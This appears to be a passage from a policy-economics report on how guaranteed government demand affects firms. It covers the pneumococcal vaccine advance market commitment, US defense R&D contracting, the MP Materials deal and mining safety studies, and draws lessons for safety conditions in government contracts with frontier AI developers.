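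A stricter contract, under which the donor pays only if the manufacturer delivers a specified quantity, can do better than either version. In the model, it gives the donor the ideal capacity. Kremer and colleagues consider it similar to the US government's 2020 contract with Pfizer, which promised about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine. Paying for the factory is riskier, because the company could collect the money and then sell the factory for another use. A government that paid a developer to build a data center for public-sector work would face the same risk.

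Similar reasoning to the capacity result applies to precautions. If a developer already does enough testing to collect the full guarantee, the guarantee gives it no reason to test more. To encourage more testing, the government would have to increase the payment with the amount of testing, or withhold it until the developer had completed a specified amount.

### Close and distant targets

The pneumococcal vaccine was what Kremer and colleagues call a technologically close target. Companies had done most of the research, and donors could describe the product they wanted. A malaria vaccine was still a distant target in 2004, when Kremer and the economist Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments for diseases like malaria.

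The plain subsidy is useful for a distant target. The company must pay a research cost *R* before it can sell anything, and it will do so only if *V*(*Q*) + *βF* is at least *R*. A large enough fund can therefore lead the company to start the research, even though the fund does not affect the size of the factory it later builds.

In the basic design of an advance market commitment, the small payment by the recipient country acts as a "kill switch". This payment matters more when the target is distant, because distant targets are harder to specify. The donor has little reason to reject a useless product once its money is in a fund that can only go to the supplier. The donor and the supplier gain more if the product is approved and they divide the money. An AI contract could create a similar temptation if the agency that set the money aside also decided whether the model passed.

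Asking countries to pay for vaccines can reduce the number of doses they take. For pneumococcal vaccine, countries paid $0.20 a dose. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) estimates that abolishing this payment would have been worthwhile if the number of doses had risen by 5 percent as a result, even on assumptions that favor keeping it. India alone, which started only a limited program in 2017, might have increased the number of doses by about 53 percent. When a vaccine is close to being developed, donors can see what they are buying and have less need for country payments as a safeguard.

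Politicians may still prefer targets that are close to completion because they want results before they leave office. Companies with a nearly finished product also have more reason to lobby than companies with an early idea. Kremer and colleagues warn that these companies may lobby for a specification that includes their own approach and excludes a rival's. Frontier developers would have the same motive if a government started drafting a specification for AI models.

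### What the evaluations found

Three studies compare pneumococcal vaccine with vaccines that Gavi supported without an AMC. None is fully independent of the program, since Gavi's AMC secretariat commissioned two of them and economists who had helped design the program wrote the third.

Kremer and colleagues compare pneumococcal vaccine with rotavirus vaccine, which protects against a common cause of severe diarrhea and which Gavi paid for over much the same period. For each vaccine, they divide coverage in 73 Gavi countries by coverage worldwide and track the ratio from the year the vaccine first appeared. Coverage of pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than coverage of rotavirus vaccine did. If pneumococcal vaccine had spread only as fast as rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy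 life would have been lost. Shortages of rotavirus vaccine were also more severe, which suggests that the makers of pneumococcal vaccine expanded production faster.

A comparison with one other vaccine can't separate the effect of the advance market commitment (AMC) from the effects of other differences between the vaccines. The global coverage rate was also a fairly low standard for comparison. Coverage in Gavi countries was only about 50 percent in 2018, but already higher than in the rest of the world, where some lower-income countries paid $12 or more a dose.

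The first evaluation of results was Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), based on interviews with 57 people and more than 100 documents. Within six years, 53 Gavi countries had introduced pneumococcal vaccine. At the same stage, 19 had introduced rotavirus vaccine and 19 had introduced Hib vaccine, which also protects against meningitis. But health organizations had campaigned for pneumococcal vaccine before the AMC began, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had recommended it. By March 2015, Gavi had also spent $1.18 billion from other sources on the vaccine, compared with $851 million from the AMC fund. Boston Consulting Group therefore concludes that nobody can attribute the faster rollout to the AMC alone.

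The same evaluation found that the AMC had very little influence on research. Two suitable vaccines were already at an advanced stage when donors chose the disease, and both arrived about when their makers had expected before the AMC. Companies with less advanced vaccines didn't speed up. One of them, the Serum Institute of India, also had push funding from the Gates Foundation.

The final evaluation covers the whole decade. Its team interviewed 71 experts, reviewed more than 80 documents and compared pneumococcal vaccine with the Hib, rotavirus and human papillomavirus vaccines. The team, too, found no evidence that the AMC had accelerated research on new products. The Serum Institute's vaccine reached the market five years later than planned, and the manufacturers interviewed did not credit the AMC with stimulating their research. One likely reason is that Gavi's countries made up only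 about 10 percent of the world market by value, so companies had much more to gain from customers elsewhere. The AMC did encourage GSK and Pfizer to develop four-dose vials, which lowered the cost per dose and helped expand supply.

The effect on supply was much clearer. Deliveries to Gavi's countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017, according to Gavi's final evaluation. GSK and Pfizer together invested about $500 million in extra capacity. They had planned some of this expansion before the AMC, but Boston Consulting Group found that each had expanded further in response to it.

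Uptake also rose. National officials adopted the vaccine because the disease was common, doses were available and Gavi promoted the vaccine. The program's designers had assumed that officials would respond to the promise of stable prices and long-term supply, but few officials knew much about the AMC. Gavi accepts in its summary of the evaluation that demand might have been high without an AMC.

### Price, shortages and the missing counterfactual

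The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is much harsher in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020). It argues that donors chose the wrong disease if they wanted to encourage research, because a vaccine had been on the market since 2000 and only its price kept it from poor countries. By mid-2020 Pfizer and GSK had received 82 percent of the fund, while the Serum Institute had been awarded 5 percent. Pfizer and GSK had cut their prices by only about 15 percent in a decade. MSF also objects that the donors agreed to the $3.50 cap without knowing the companies' costs, and thinks they could have set it lower.

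Shortages were another complaint. According to MSF, a shortfall of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF blames demand forecasts that were too low, but according to Gavi's final evaluation they were too high. Boston Consulting Group's explanation seems more convincing: UNICEF deliberately left part of the forecast demand without a contract, to reserve money for a third manufacturer, and GSK and Pfizer expanded less than they might have with larger orders. The donors thus gave up some short-term supply in the hope of more competition later, but competition remained weak because the third manufacturer was late.

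The economists answer the complaint about price by pointing to the reservation price, the lowest price at which a company will take part. It can be well above the cost of making a dose, because the company also has to recover the cost of its factory and may fear that richer countries will demand the same discount. The donors didn't know the reservation price, and offering too little would have been a much worse mistake than wasting some money by offering too much, because children might have got no vaccine.

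Kremer and colleagues examine whether donors should have offered $2 instead of $3.50. Suppose donors could have bought a year of healthy life through other spending for $1,638, the average income per person in Gavi's countries in 2009. The lower offer would then have been better only if the chance of the companies refusing it was below 1.5 percent. At $150 per year of healthy life, the threshold would have been about 25 percent.

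The calculation justifies a generous opening price well, but it is less convincing for the price the donors kept paying. Both companies continued to supply the vaccine at $2.90 a dose, although one probably had much higher costs than the other. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of them would probably have taken part for less. Their formal model predicts this kind of dispute. When a donor can't observe costs, the best contract can leave a low-cost supplier with extra profit that critics will later call a giveaway.

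The argument for paying generously is even weaker for AI, because a government that loses one supplier of a general-purpose model can usually buy a similar model from another. It can therefore bargain harder, including over safety conditions.

Nobody knows what would have happened without the AMC. Kremer and colleagues cite estimates that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives and, at the program's initial prices, cost $83 per year of healthy life. Both figures measure the benefit of the vaccine, which Gavi had decided to offer in 2006, before the AMC existed. Gavi had not bought the vaccine before the AMC, so evaluators have no earlier price to compare with the $3.50. Kremer and colleagues argue that the vaccine is so cost-effective that even a small chance that the AMC sped up adoption would justify the program. That is a reasonable case for spending the money, but it doesn't show how much the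 guarantee changed the companies' behavior.

### How the safety condition worked

A manufacturer could not collect any of the subsidy until its vaccine had passed a safety test. WHO's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2007) made the standard public well before the first contracts, setting minimum requirements that included effectiveness, safety, dosing and packaging. A new vaccine's safety had to be "comparable to, or better than" that of the pneumococcal vaccine already on the market, and the manufacturer had to keep monitoring for problems after sales began.

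Under Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment Procedures Memorandum* (2011), a manufacturer first registered and accepted the program's terms. It agreed to report promptly any event that could lead to its suspension, and to cover claims against Gavi, the donors and the recipient governments over the use of its vaccine, unless those parties were at fault.

Next, the manufacturer sent a technical file to WHO for prequalification, the procedure by which WHO decides whether a vaccine is acceptable for United Nations agencies to buy. Once WHO had accepted the file for review, the manufacturer could apply to the AMC. If the vaccine then failed prequalification, it was ineligible. If it passed, WHO wrote a report on how the vaccine met each criterion WHO was responsible for, including safety.

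The application then went to the program's Independent Assessment Committee, which checked whether the vaccine suited the countries that would use it. For example, the vaccine had to cover the strains that caused at least 60 percent of serious infections in the target region and be suitable for babies from six weeks of age. The committee published its minutes, and no manufacturer, court or other body could overturn its decisions.

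UNICEF could sign a provisional supply agreement while a vaccine was still going through these steps. The agreement gave the manufacturer the right to supply the vaccine under the AMC only once the vaccine had qualified. The manufacturer could therefore plan its factory around a known order, but it bore the risk that the vaccine would not qualify.

There is no sign that the donors relaxed the prequalification requirement, although they had good reasons to. They had reserved money for a third manufacturer and accepted shortages as a result, yet the Serum Institute won its share of the fund only after its vaccine had qualified. The companies also needed prequalification for changes to existing products. Four-dose vials were attractive when supply was short, but the companies had to run clinical studies for them, and Boston Consulting Group noted at the end of 2015 that the new vial had not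 yet passed prequalification and that nobody had bought it. A frontier developer that updates its models every few months would find that kind of retesting very slow.

The condition probably held because the donors didn't have to build a new testing system. WHO already assessed vaccines for United Nations agencies, so manufacturers knew the procedure and had reason to trust it. The assessment committee also protected them against donors who might use a strict reading of the specification to avoid paying. Enforcement was fairly easy because payment came after the test. UNICEF only had to wait, whereas a buyer that pays first has to recover its money from a supplier that has already spent it. Waiting for the Serum Institute also did not leave children without any vaccine, because GSK and Pfizer were both delivering by then.

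The safety standard was not especially demanding for GSK and Pfizer, because their vaccines had to be about as safe as one already on sale and both companies needed approval in rich countries anyway. The standard may have kept safety from declining while output grew fiftyfold, but it probably didn't improve safety. The evaluators didn't test either possibility, because the program's objectives concerned research, supply and uptake. After a vaccine qualifies, its safety still depends on careful manufacturing, which can fail even at a supplier with government backing, as it did when a US plant contaminated Covid-19 vaccine.

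### What carries over to AI

Capable AI models already exist and have many customers, so most government guarantees for AI would be commitments for a close target. The vaccine evidence suggests that such a guarantee would expand deployment more than research. Developers would add capacity to serve government users and adapt their existing models to government needs, much as GSK and Pfizer redesigned their vials.

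The pneumococcal fund was large and lasted a decade, yet two evaluations found that it had little or no effect on the pace of research. This offers some reassurance to people who worry that a guarantee would speed up the AI race. Government orders are also likely to be a small part of a frontier developer's market, as Gavi's were for the vaccine companies. But a data center that runs today's AI model can also help train its successor, whereas a vaccine factory can't be used to invent the next vaccine. Money also leads to progress faster in AI. The Serum Institute faced technical and regulatory obstacles that extra funding didn't quickly remove, while an AI developer can spend new revenue on computing power almost at once.

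A government could deliberately choose a distant target, such as a reliable method for detecting deception by AI models. The vaccine model suggests that a large enough fund could encourage the research. To avoid paying for a useless method, the government could require developers or agencies to pay part of the price, as the recipient countries did for vaccines.

The reserve for a third manufacturer contributed to shortages, but it also meant that a company arriving years late could still win a contract. Kremer and colleagues note that, for a distant target, rewarding later entrants weakens the incentive to be first, and they count this as a drawback because the world needs the first vaccine quickly. In an AI race, a weaker incentive to be first could be an advantage, since a developer that stops to run more tests would have less to lose. A similar reserve would have to be worth much more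 than the Serum Institute's 5 percent to change a frontier developer's plans.

An AI contract could fairly easily copy the provisional agreements and the rule of paying after the test, while the standard and the assessor would be much harder to copy. Requiring a product to be "comparable to, or better than" the previous one is sensible for a vaccine that does the same job, but a new AI model may have dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked. WHO has the standing to decide whether a vaccine is safe enough to buy, but no organization yet has that standing for AI models.

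## Studies of how guaranteed defense demand changes firms

Vaccine donors put their promise in writing and set money aside for it. US defense agencies can get a similar response from companies without a written promise, because a company that wins a research contract often expects production orders to follow. Economists have used the long record of federal contracts to study how firms behave when they can count on the government as a customer. These studies measure research, investment and financial health. None measures safety, so they can't show whether a guarantee makes a company more careful.

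### An unwritten promise

The most detailed evidence is in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* by Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), which matches $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to companies listed on US stock markets. Cioaca's dissertation, *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (2025), gives the full analysis of 4,520 companies between 1980 and 2015.

Belenzon and Cioaca use "guaranteed demand" to mean the expectation of a production contract. An agency pays several companies for research and development (R&D), picks the best result, and then gives the winner the production contract without competition. The agency isn't bound to do this, so it isn't a demand guarantee in the strict sense. Federal records don't show which production contract followed from which research contract, so Belenzon and Cioaca have to infer the promise from how companies behave.

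A company that wins an R&D contract can reasonably expect production contracts to follow. Of the companies that won an R&D contract, 81 percent later received at least one production contract without competition, compared with 35 percent of those that never won an R&D contract. Companies that win R&D contracts are also much larger, which probably explains part of the gap. The average contractor received $84 million a year in production contracts and $17 million in R&D contracts.

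In April 2021 NASA gave SpaceX a $2.9 billion contract to develop a lunar lander and dropped two competitors, including Blue Origin. Three months later Blue Origin offered to put up to $2 billion of its own money into the work if NASA let it back in. Cioaca explains the offer by the billions of dollars in later orders that the winner could expect.

### Competing for position

Belenzon and Cioaca model the research stage as a contest between two companies. If they put in efforts *e*₁ and *e*₂, the first company wins with probability *e*₁/(*e*₁ + *e*₂). Let *P* be the value of winning and *g* the cost of a unit of effort. The first company's expected profit from the contest is

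*Pe*₁/(*e*₁ + *e*₂) − *ge*₁,

and when both companies choose their best response, each puts in

*e* = *P*/(4*g*).

Each company therefore spends a quarter of the prize. If winning is worth $40 million, each spends $10 million. If the winner also expects $160 million of profit from production, the prize rises to $200 million and each spends $50 million, and the loser gets nothing in return.

A shrewd government would keep the prize from growing like that. Suppose it would otherwise pay $40 million for the research and then buy the product at auction for $100 million. It could instead promise the whole job to the research winner. If that company can also manufacture, it adds a bidder to the production auction, which might lower the price to $90 million. The government can then offer $130 million for everything. The winner still has $40 million left after paying for production, so it works just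 as hard on the research, and the government saves $10 million. Here the promise shifts some of the research cost to the company without making the contest more intense.

Investors' behavior suggests that governments set real prizes less precisely. *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* measures how share prices react when a company wins an R&D contract. On average, the company's market value rises by 19 times the contract's maximum payment, so a $10 million contract would add about $190 million. The distribution is very uneven, since only 7.5 percent of firms ever received a contract in the top quarter by value. The gains are linked to later production contracts only when the agency awards those contracts without competition.

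This looks much like the races in economic models of AI development, where haste is worthwhile when the gap between winning and losing is large. An expected production contract for a single winner widens that gap. The contest model doesn't include accidents, and "effort" in it means work on quality, so it doesn't predict that companies will cut precautions. But a company competing this way has little reason to spend on anything except what the buyer will judge. If an agency gave several frontier developers small prototype contracts and seemed likely to keep the winner for years, the developers would probably put their own money into the abilities the agency tested.

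Losing a contest is less final for a company when the buyer keeps a second supplier, or "second source," in business. In May 2023, NASA awarded Blue Origin a contract worth up to $3.4 billion for a second lander. If Blue Origin had been sure of that contract in 2021, it would have had less reason to offer $2 billion to stay in the first contest.

### How much companies respond

Directly comparing companies' contracts with their research spending would be misleading. A company with a promising technology may attract contracts and spend more on research anyway, while a struggling one may get contracts because the Pentagon wants to keep it in business. Belenzon and Cioaca therefore predict each company's R&D contracts from events largely outside its control. One predictor is the amount of R&D contracts going to the rest of its industry. Another uses the difference between the budget an agency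 requested and what Congress approved, which depends partly on political bargaining.

By this method, another $10 million of R&D contracts leads the average company to spend $5.3 million more of its own money on R&D, with an uncertainty range of roughly $1 million to $9 million. Without the predictors, the same calculation gives only about $0.4 million. Cioaca takes the difference as a sign that agencies steer contracts towards firms or fields in trouble, which hides the effect in the raw data. That is plausible, but the predictors raise the estimate twelvefold, so the result depends heavily on whether they are sound. An industry that gets more research contracts may also get more orders for its existing products, which could account for some of the extra spending. Companies can also charge part of their own R&D back to the government as overhead on other contracts, so the $5.3 million is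 not entirely private money.

*Has Corporate Science Really Declined* (Knott, 2025) cites estimates in a similar range. In national data, each dollar of federal R&D contracts drew in 27 cents of private R&D, and more recent studies put the effect at about twice that.

Companies put more of the extra money into science than into product development. The same $10 million raised the number of scientific papers by about 3 percent and the number of renowned scientists employed by about 12 percent, but had no clear effect on patents. Belenzon and Cioaca expected this pattern because an agency can't easily tell how hard a company is trying in basic research, so it has more need to offer a large reward at the end. In product development, the agency can watch the engineers work and pay for their hours.

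The end of the Cold War provides a separate test, because military budgets fell sharply while some industries received large increases in R&D contracts for geopolitical reasons between 1991 and 1994. Belenzon and Cioaca compared 111 companies in those industries that had held R&D contracts in the early 1980s with 1,284 companies that had not. The first group published more and hired more renowned scientists, but their total R&D spending didn't rise, which conflicts with the $5.3 million estimate. They may have moved money from development to research. If so, a promise of later orders may change what a company works on more reliably than how much it spends.

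Contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, help to show whether companies respond to expected orders or only to research money. DARPA pays for research but buys almost nothing afterwards, and it awarded only 0.2 percent of its production contracts without competition, compared with between 50 and 58 percent for the Army, Navy and Air Force. Research contracts from the three services led companies to publish more, but DARPA's did not. The increase in publishing also appeared in large companies, which can usually manufacture what they invent, but not in small ones. It was nearly three times as large in industries where production contracts without competition were common, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an equal effect in other industries.

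The most encouraging finding for safety is that the additional papers were cited by rivals' patents but not by the company's own. Companies were funding research that helped competitors at least as much as themselves, which the commercial market rewards poorly. Much AI safety research is similar, since a published method for detecting deception helps every developer. The prospect of government orders might encourage developers to do such research if they believed the agency would choose its supplier partly on that basis.

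### Why the effect weakened

To make federal purchasing cheaper and fairer, Congress required open competition, with some exceptions, in 1984 and told agencies in 1994 to prefer products already on the commercial market. The share of production spending that agencies awarded without competition fell from 57 percent in 1980 to 34 percent in 2020, while commercial purchases grew to 27 percent of all contract spending. Companies that publish no science received 6 percent of contract dollars in 1980 and 42 percent in 2015. Winning a research competition had become a less reliable way to get a production contract, and Belenzon and Cioaca find that R&D contracts prompted less corporate research as a result.

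Cioaca suspects that the separation also made it harder to turn research into products. The government canceled or reduced 3 percent of its contract commitments in 2001 and 5 percent in 2020. That is weak evidence of failure, because agencies also release leftover money when they close a contract that went well.

Agencies mostly buy AI as commercial software, so an unwritten promise of later orders is probably a weak way to draw in safety research. A government that wanted such research would have to put its promise in the contract. But open competition for production gives the loser of a prototype contest another chance, so the reforms that weakened the incentive to do research should also have weakened the incentive to race.

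### Specifying the work or leaving it open

How specifically a buyer describes what it wants also changes who responds. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied a US Air Force program that funds R&D at small companies. From 2018, the Air Force ran two kinds of competition side by side. In the conventional kind, it named the technology it wanted. For example, one call was to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials" (Microeconomic Insights, *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*). In the open kind, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use.

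To isolate the effect of winning, Howell and colleagues compared companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly missed one in the same competition. Open awards made companies more likely to raise venture capital, obtain patents and win later defense contracts outside the program. Conventional awards had none of these effects, but they did make companies more likely to win further awards from the same program, which Howell and colleagues called "fostering incumbency" in a 2021 version of the paper.

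Open topics also drew companies that were almost ten years younger on average, half the size, and less likely to have worked with the Pentagon before, according to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2021). But differences in applicants can't explain the whole result, because winning also helped innovation in conventional competitions with less specific topics.

These small research awards are very different from a purchase guarantee for a frontier developer, but they point to a difficulty with safety conditions, which must be specific enough for an outsider to check. A contract that prescribes one testing method in detail could favor companies that are good at that method, even after better methods appear. A government could reduce this problem by specifying the result a developer must demonstrate and leaving the method open. It could also run open competitions for testing methods, where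 it is less sure what it wants and small firms may have better ideas.

### Steady orders in a downturn

Government orders helped companies during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, when other customers disappeared. *Government as Customer of Last Resort* (Goldman and Strahan, 2020) compared federal contractors with similar firms that had less government business. By 2009 the contractors had 15 percent higher market value, 18 percent higher capital spending and 26 percent more bank credit, and nearby firms had also benefited.

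This is fairly good evidence that a company with secure orders keeps investing when others cut back, which is one part of the hopeful view of guarantees. But the contractors in 2009 could choose which spending to protect, and capital spending is easier to justify to a bank than a testing team that brings in no revenue.

The effect also depends on when the contract pays most. If it pays most when a developer's commercial business is failing, it makes losing less painful and so helps narrow the gap between the payoffs of winning and losing. That gap is what makes rushing attractive. During a boom, the same contract mainly adds income and leaves the gap much the same.

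### Where contractors' cash went

The Pentagon also pays defense contractors for much of their work before they deliver it, an advantage most companies lack. GAO's *Contract Financing* reports that these advance payments totaled more than $100 billion over fiscal years 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the Pentagon published its first full review of its contract financing policies in over 35 years. Three universities and a federally funded research center did most of the analysis, which covered two decades, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Defense Contract Finance Study*.

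The review found that the industry was financially healthy. According to HSToday, it concluded that the large traditional contractors did better than comparable commercial companies on many financial measures, helped by the Pentagon's early payments. Profit margins and cash generation were higher in 2010–2019 than in the decade before. Yet contractors spent a smaller share on their own research and capital investment, while cash paid to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks rose by 73 percent. Army Technology's *US Pentagon must create a level playing field for subcontractors* attributes these figures to an analysis by Darden, the University of Virginia's business school.

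POGO, a watchdog group often critical of contractors, reports in *Defense Industry Crying Wolf on Its Finances* that the ten largest contractors spent a shrinking share of the cash they had available for research on research. Their share fell from about 52 percent to 33 percent between 2000 and 2019, while the share for the rest of the industry fell from about 53 percent to 25 percent. From 2010 to 2019, the top ten paid shareholders $17 billion more than they generated in cash. Pentagon officials called the decline in research "surprising" and "perplexing", since the government reimburses much of the cost.

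The figures don't quite establish POGO's conclusion that contractors enriched shareholders at the expense of investment. Investment spending could have held steady while falling as a share of available cash if that cash grew, though for the top ten contractors it would have had to grow by about 58 percent. The review also compares two decades that differed in many ways besides payment policy. Still, the figures show little if any sign that better cash flow made contractors invest more.

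Belenzon and Cioaca found that companies spent more on research when research could win them a production contract. The finance review looked at cash that companies received whether or not they did any research, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. An AI developer would be more likely to spend extra cash on computing power than to pay it out to shareholders, but nothing in the defense record suggests that it would spend the money on safety precautions unless the contract required it to.

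### A price floor with an owner's stake

The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with the rare-earth company MP Materials included a ten-year price floor of $110 per kilogram and a promise that defense and commercial customers would buy every magnet from a planned factory for ten years after its construction, according to the company's announcement in Magnetics Magazine. The Center on Global Energy Policy describes the floor as protection against Chinese overproduction, which has repeatedly pushed prices down and hurt mines elsewhere. At a market price of $60 per kilogram, the floor is worth $50 per kilogram, or $50 million for every thousand metric tons.

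Mining Weekly's *MP Materials lands multibillion-dollar Pentagon deal* (2025) reports that the Pentagon also agreed to buy $400 million of MP Materials' preferred shares and received the right to buy more, which could make it the largest shareholder, with about 15 percent of the company. Quartr's *MP Materials (MP) Status Update summary* (2026) also lists a $150 million loan for separating heavy rare earths and a guarantee of $140 million in yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, rising by 2 percent a year. The guaranteed earnings would total about $1.5 billion over ten years.

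In return, the company has to build the factory, which is meant to reach a capacity of 10,000 metric tons a year by 2028. It also has to share some of the gains if the business does well. *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025) describes this profit sharing alongside the price guarantee. The main terms concern output, price and ownership. They give the company strong reasons to expand and the government a share of the proceeds, but leave safety at the mine and factory to ordinary regulation.

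An earnings guarantee could help with safety. A company normally pays for precautions out of its profits, but if the government tops up earnings to a fixed level, the government pays for them whenever earnings are below that level. The company then has less reason to economize on precautions. It also has less reason to economize on everything else, so the government would need to decide which costs count when calculating earnings.

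Ownership is more troubling because a government that owned 15 percent of a frontier developer would lose money whenever it withheld a payment or delayed a release over a failed safety test. However, it would also have better access to information and some say in how the company was run.

### Conditions added after the fact

Governments can set some conditions after they have started buying. In January 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (White House, 2026), against the pattern of spending that the finance review had described. The order directs the Secretary of War to identify contractors that buy back shares or pay dividends while they perform poorly, invest too little of their own capital, neglect government work or produce too slowly. An identified contractor has 15 days to submit a plan to fix the problems, approved by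 its board. If the Secretary finds the plan inadequate, he can use existing contract remedies or the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industrial production.

The order's opening section bars such contractors from paying dividends or buying back shares, "effective immediately", but its operative provisions only require the Secretary to put a ban into future contracts and renewals within 60 days. For contracts already in force, they rely on powers the government already had. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order gives the Secretary considerable discretion, and another firm, Reed Smith, points out that it doesn't define its key terms or how to measure performance. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a measure that would restrict buybacks by defense contractors, as Jamison (2026) reports in *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting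 Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks*.

The government can tighten its terms later, most easily when a contract comes up for renewal. This is useful for AI because nobody can list in advance every test that a model three years from now should pass. Short, frequently renewed contracts would give the government more chances to update its safety conditions, but would give the developer less of the security that a guarantee is supposed to provide.

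None of the order's triggers concerns safety, and several reward speed. It calls for future contracts to tie executives' bonuses to on-time delivery and increased production, and it lets the Secretary cap salaries at a company whose "production speed" he finds insufficient. If the Pentagon applied such a clause to a frontier developer, executives could lose pay for delaying a model to run more tests.

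Conditions that the government adds later can also make a supplier harder for outsiders to check. Under a November 2026 order, contractors must report requests from Congress to the administration and withhold anything the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts (Wakeman 2026, *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*). A developer that depended on government orders would then have reason to hesitate before telling a congressional committee about a safety problem that the administration preferred to keep quiet.

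## Natural experiments on demand and accidents

Mines offer better evidence on safety than the studies of defense contractors, because US mines must report injuries and the prices of many metals move for reasons no single mine controls. These price changes create what economists call a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some firms and not for others, much as a researcher would in a trial. A sudden rise in the price of copper affects a copper mine roughly as a generous purchase contract would affect a frontier developer, since both make output more valuable.

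*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) used such price changes to find out whether strong demand makes mines safer or more dangerous. It could do either, because a richer mine can afford to replace worn equipment but also gives up more revenue for every hour its workers spend in training instead of digging.

### A mine's choice between output and safety

In the model of Charles and colleagues, a mine sells a quantity *q* at price *p*. The number of accidents, *A*, depends on output, on safety training *T* and on safety equipment *E*. Training takes workers away from production, so *T* falls as *q* rises. Each accident costs the mine *κ* in higher wages for dangerous work, insurance premiums and bad publicity. The mine rents safety equipment at a price *R*, which is lower for a mine in good financial health. Its profit is

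*pq* − *κA*(*q*, *T*, *E*) − *RE*.

The mine raises output until the price of one more unit only just covers the cost of the extra accidents. It adds equipment until one more piece saves no more in accident costs than its rent. When the metal price goes up, accidents change by

d*A*/d*p* = (∂*A*/∂*q*)(d*q*/d*p*) + (∂*A*/∂*T*)(d*T*/d*q*)(d*q*/d*p*) + (∂*A*/∂*E*)(d*E*/d*p*).

The first term is positive because the mine works faster and moves into deeper or less stable ground. The second is also positive, because the mine achieves the extra output partly by reducing training. Both reflect the opportunity cost of safety. The third is negative because a higher price improves the mine's finances, which makes equipment cheaper and leads the mine to use more of it. Theory alone can't determine whether the total is positive or negative.

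The prediction is clearer if the mine receives extra cash but its metal price stays the same. Another ton of ore is worth no more than before, so output and training don't change. The cash affects accidents only through equipment, so accidents should fall.

That prediction assumes that better equipment doesn't make extra output any less dangerous. Without this assumption, cash could lead to more accidents or fewer, because a mine with better equipment can speed up at less risk and may choose to do so. Similarly, an AI developer that gets better at catching dangerous behavior in its models might respond by releasing them sooner.

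### When metal prices rose

Charles and colleagues collected quarterly world prices for 16 metals between 1983 and 2015 and matched them with the reports of more than 1,700 US mines. The United States produces less than a tenth of the world's output of almost all these metals, so a single mine can't affect the price. The prices also move at different times. When the Soviet Union broke up, for example, Russia sold large amounts of aluminum abroad and the aluminum price fell, but the prices of other metals hardly changed. Charles and colleagues compared each mine with itself a year earlier and removed changes common to all mines.

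After a 1 percent rise in the metal price, the average mine employed nearly 0.25 percent more workers in the next quarter and increased total working hours by 0.33 percent. Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15 percent. If that relationship held for large changes, doubling the price would raise that rate by about 11 percent.

In routine inspections, safety inspectors also found 0.13 percent more violations after a 1 percent price rise, and 0.05 percent more violations involving high negligence, meaning the operator was in a position to know about the danger and had no good excuse. Managers therefore seem to have put less effort into safety, since tired or hurried workers alone wouldn't explain the increase.

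New workers account for part of the increase in injuries. Injuries rose by 0.15 percent among people with less than six months at the mine and by 0.05 percent among those who had been there longer. The increase was also larger in underground mines (0.19 percent), which can dig new tunnels when the price is high, than in surface mines (0.11 percent), whose pits have fixed boundaries. The evidence for this second difference is fairly weak, but the difference fits the model, since a firm that can speed up easily has more to gain from doing so.

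The figure of 0.15 percent per worker warrants some caution. The number of injuries rose by only 0.14 percent while hours rose by 0.33 percent, which would imply a lower injury rate. The discrepancy probably arises because mines reported no injuries or no work in many quarters. Charles and colleagues add small constants to handle these zeros, and the choice of constant can change the estimate. The increase in the number of injuries also appears with a method that needs no constant. The inspection results are consistent with this increase, although inspectors have more to find at a busier mine.

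### Cash without a reason to hurry

To separate the effect of cash from the effect of a higher price, Charles and colleagues looked at companies that own mines producing different metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine and the silver price rises, it can spend some of the extra money at the gold mine, but it has no new reason to speed up work there because the gold price hasn't risen.

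The data include 336 such mines, belonging to 79 companies. A 1 percent rise in the average price of the sister mines' metals led to 0.021 percent fewer injuries, whereas the same rise in the price of a mine's own metal led to 0.12 percent more. The result was similar for sister mines in other counties, so companies probably weren't just moving workers between neighboring sites. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company didn't produce had no effect.

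The harm from a higher price looks almost six times as large as the benefit from a sister mine's cash, but the two figures aren't effects of the same amount of money. The owner may keep most of the silver profits or spend them elsewhere. The comparison is good evidence that cash improves safety and a higher price worsens it, but a government can't use it to work out how many dollars of one would offset a dollar of the other.

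At mines whose owners had no other mines, injuries rose by about 0.07 percent when the price of their own output rose by 1 percent, compared with 0.16 percent at mines in larger groups. Charles and colleagues expected this, because a mine on its own is more likely to be short of cash, so a price rise pays for some safety equipment it couldn't afford before. A mine in a larger group can already draw on its owner's money. The statistical evidence for the difference is borderline. Still, a frontier developer that can easily raise money from investors looks more like a mine in a larger group, so extra revenue is less likely to pay for precautions it couldn't otherwise afford.

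### Tight budgets and busy factories

Earlier research seemed to conflict. Some studies found that firms with more money had fewer accidents, while others found that injuries rose in economic booms, when most firms have more money. The mining results suggest that both findings can be right, because a boom gives firms more cash and a reason to hurry.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, provide some of the best evidence on cash. They matched injury records from US workplaces with company accounts for 2002 to 2009 and studied three events that changed how much cash firms had:

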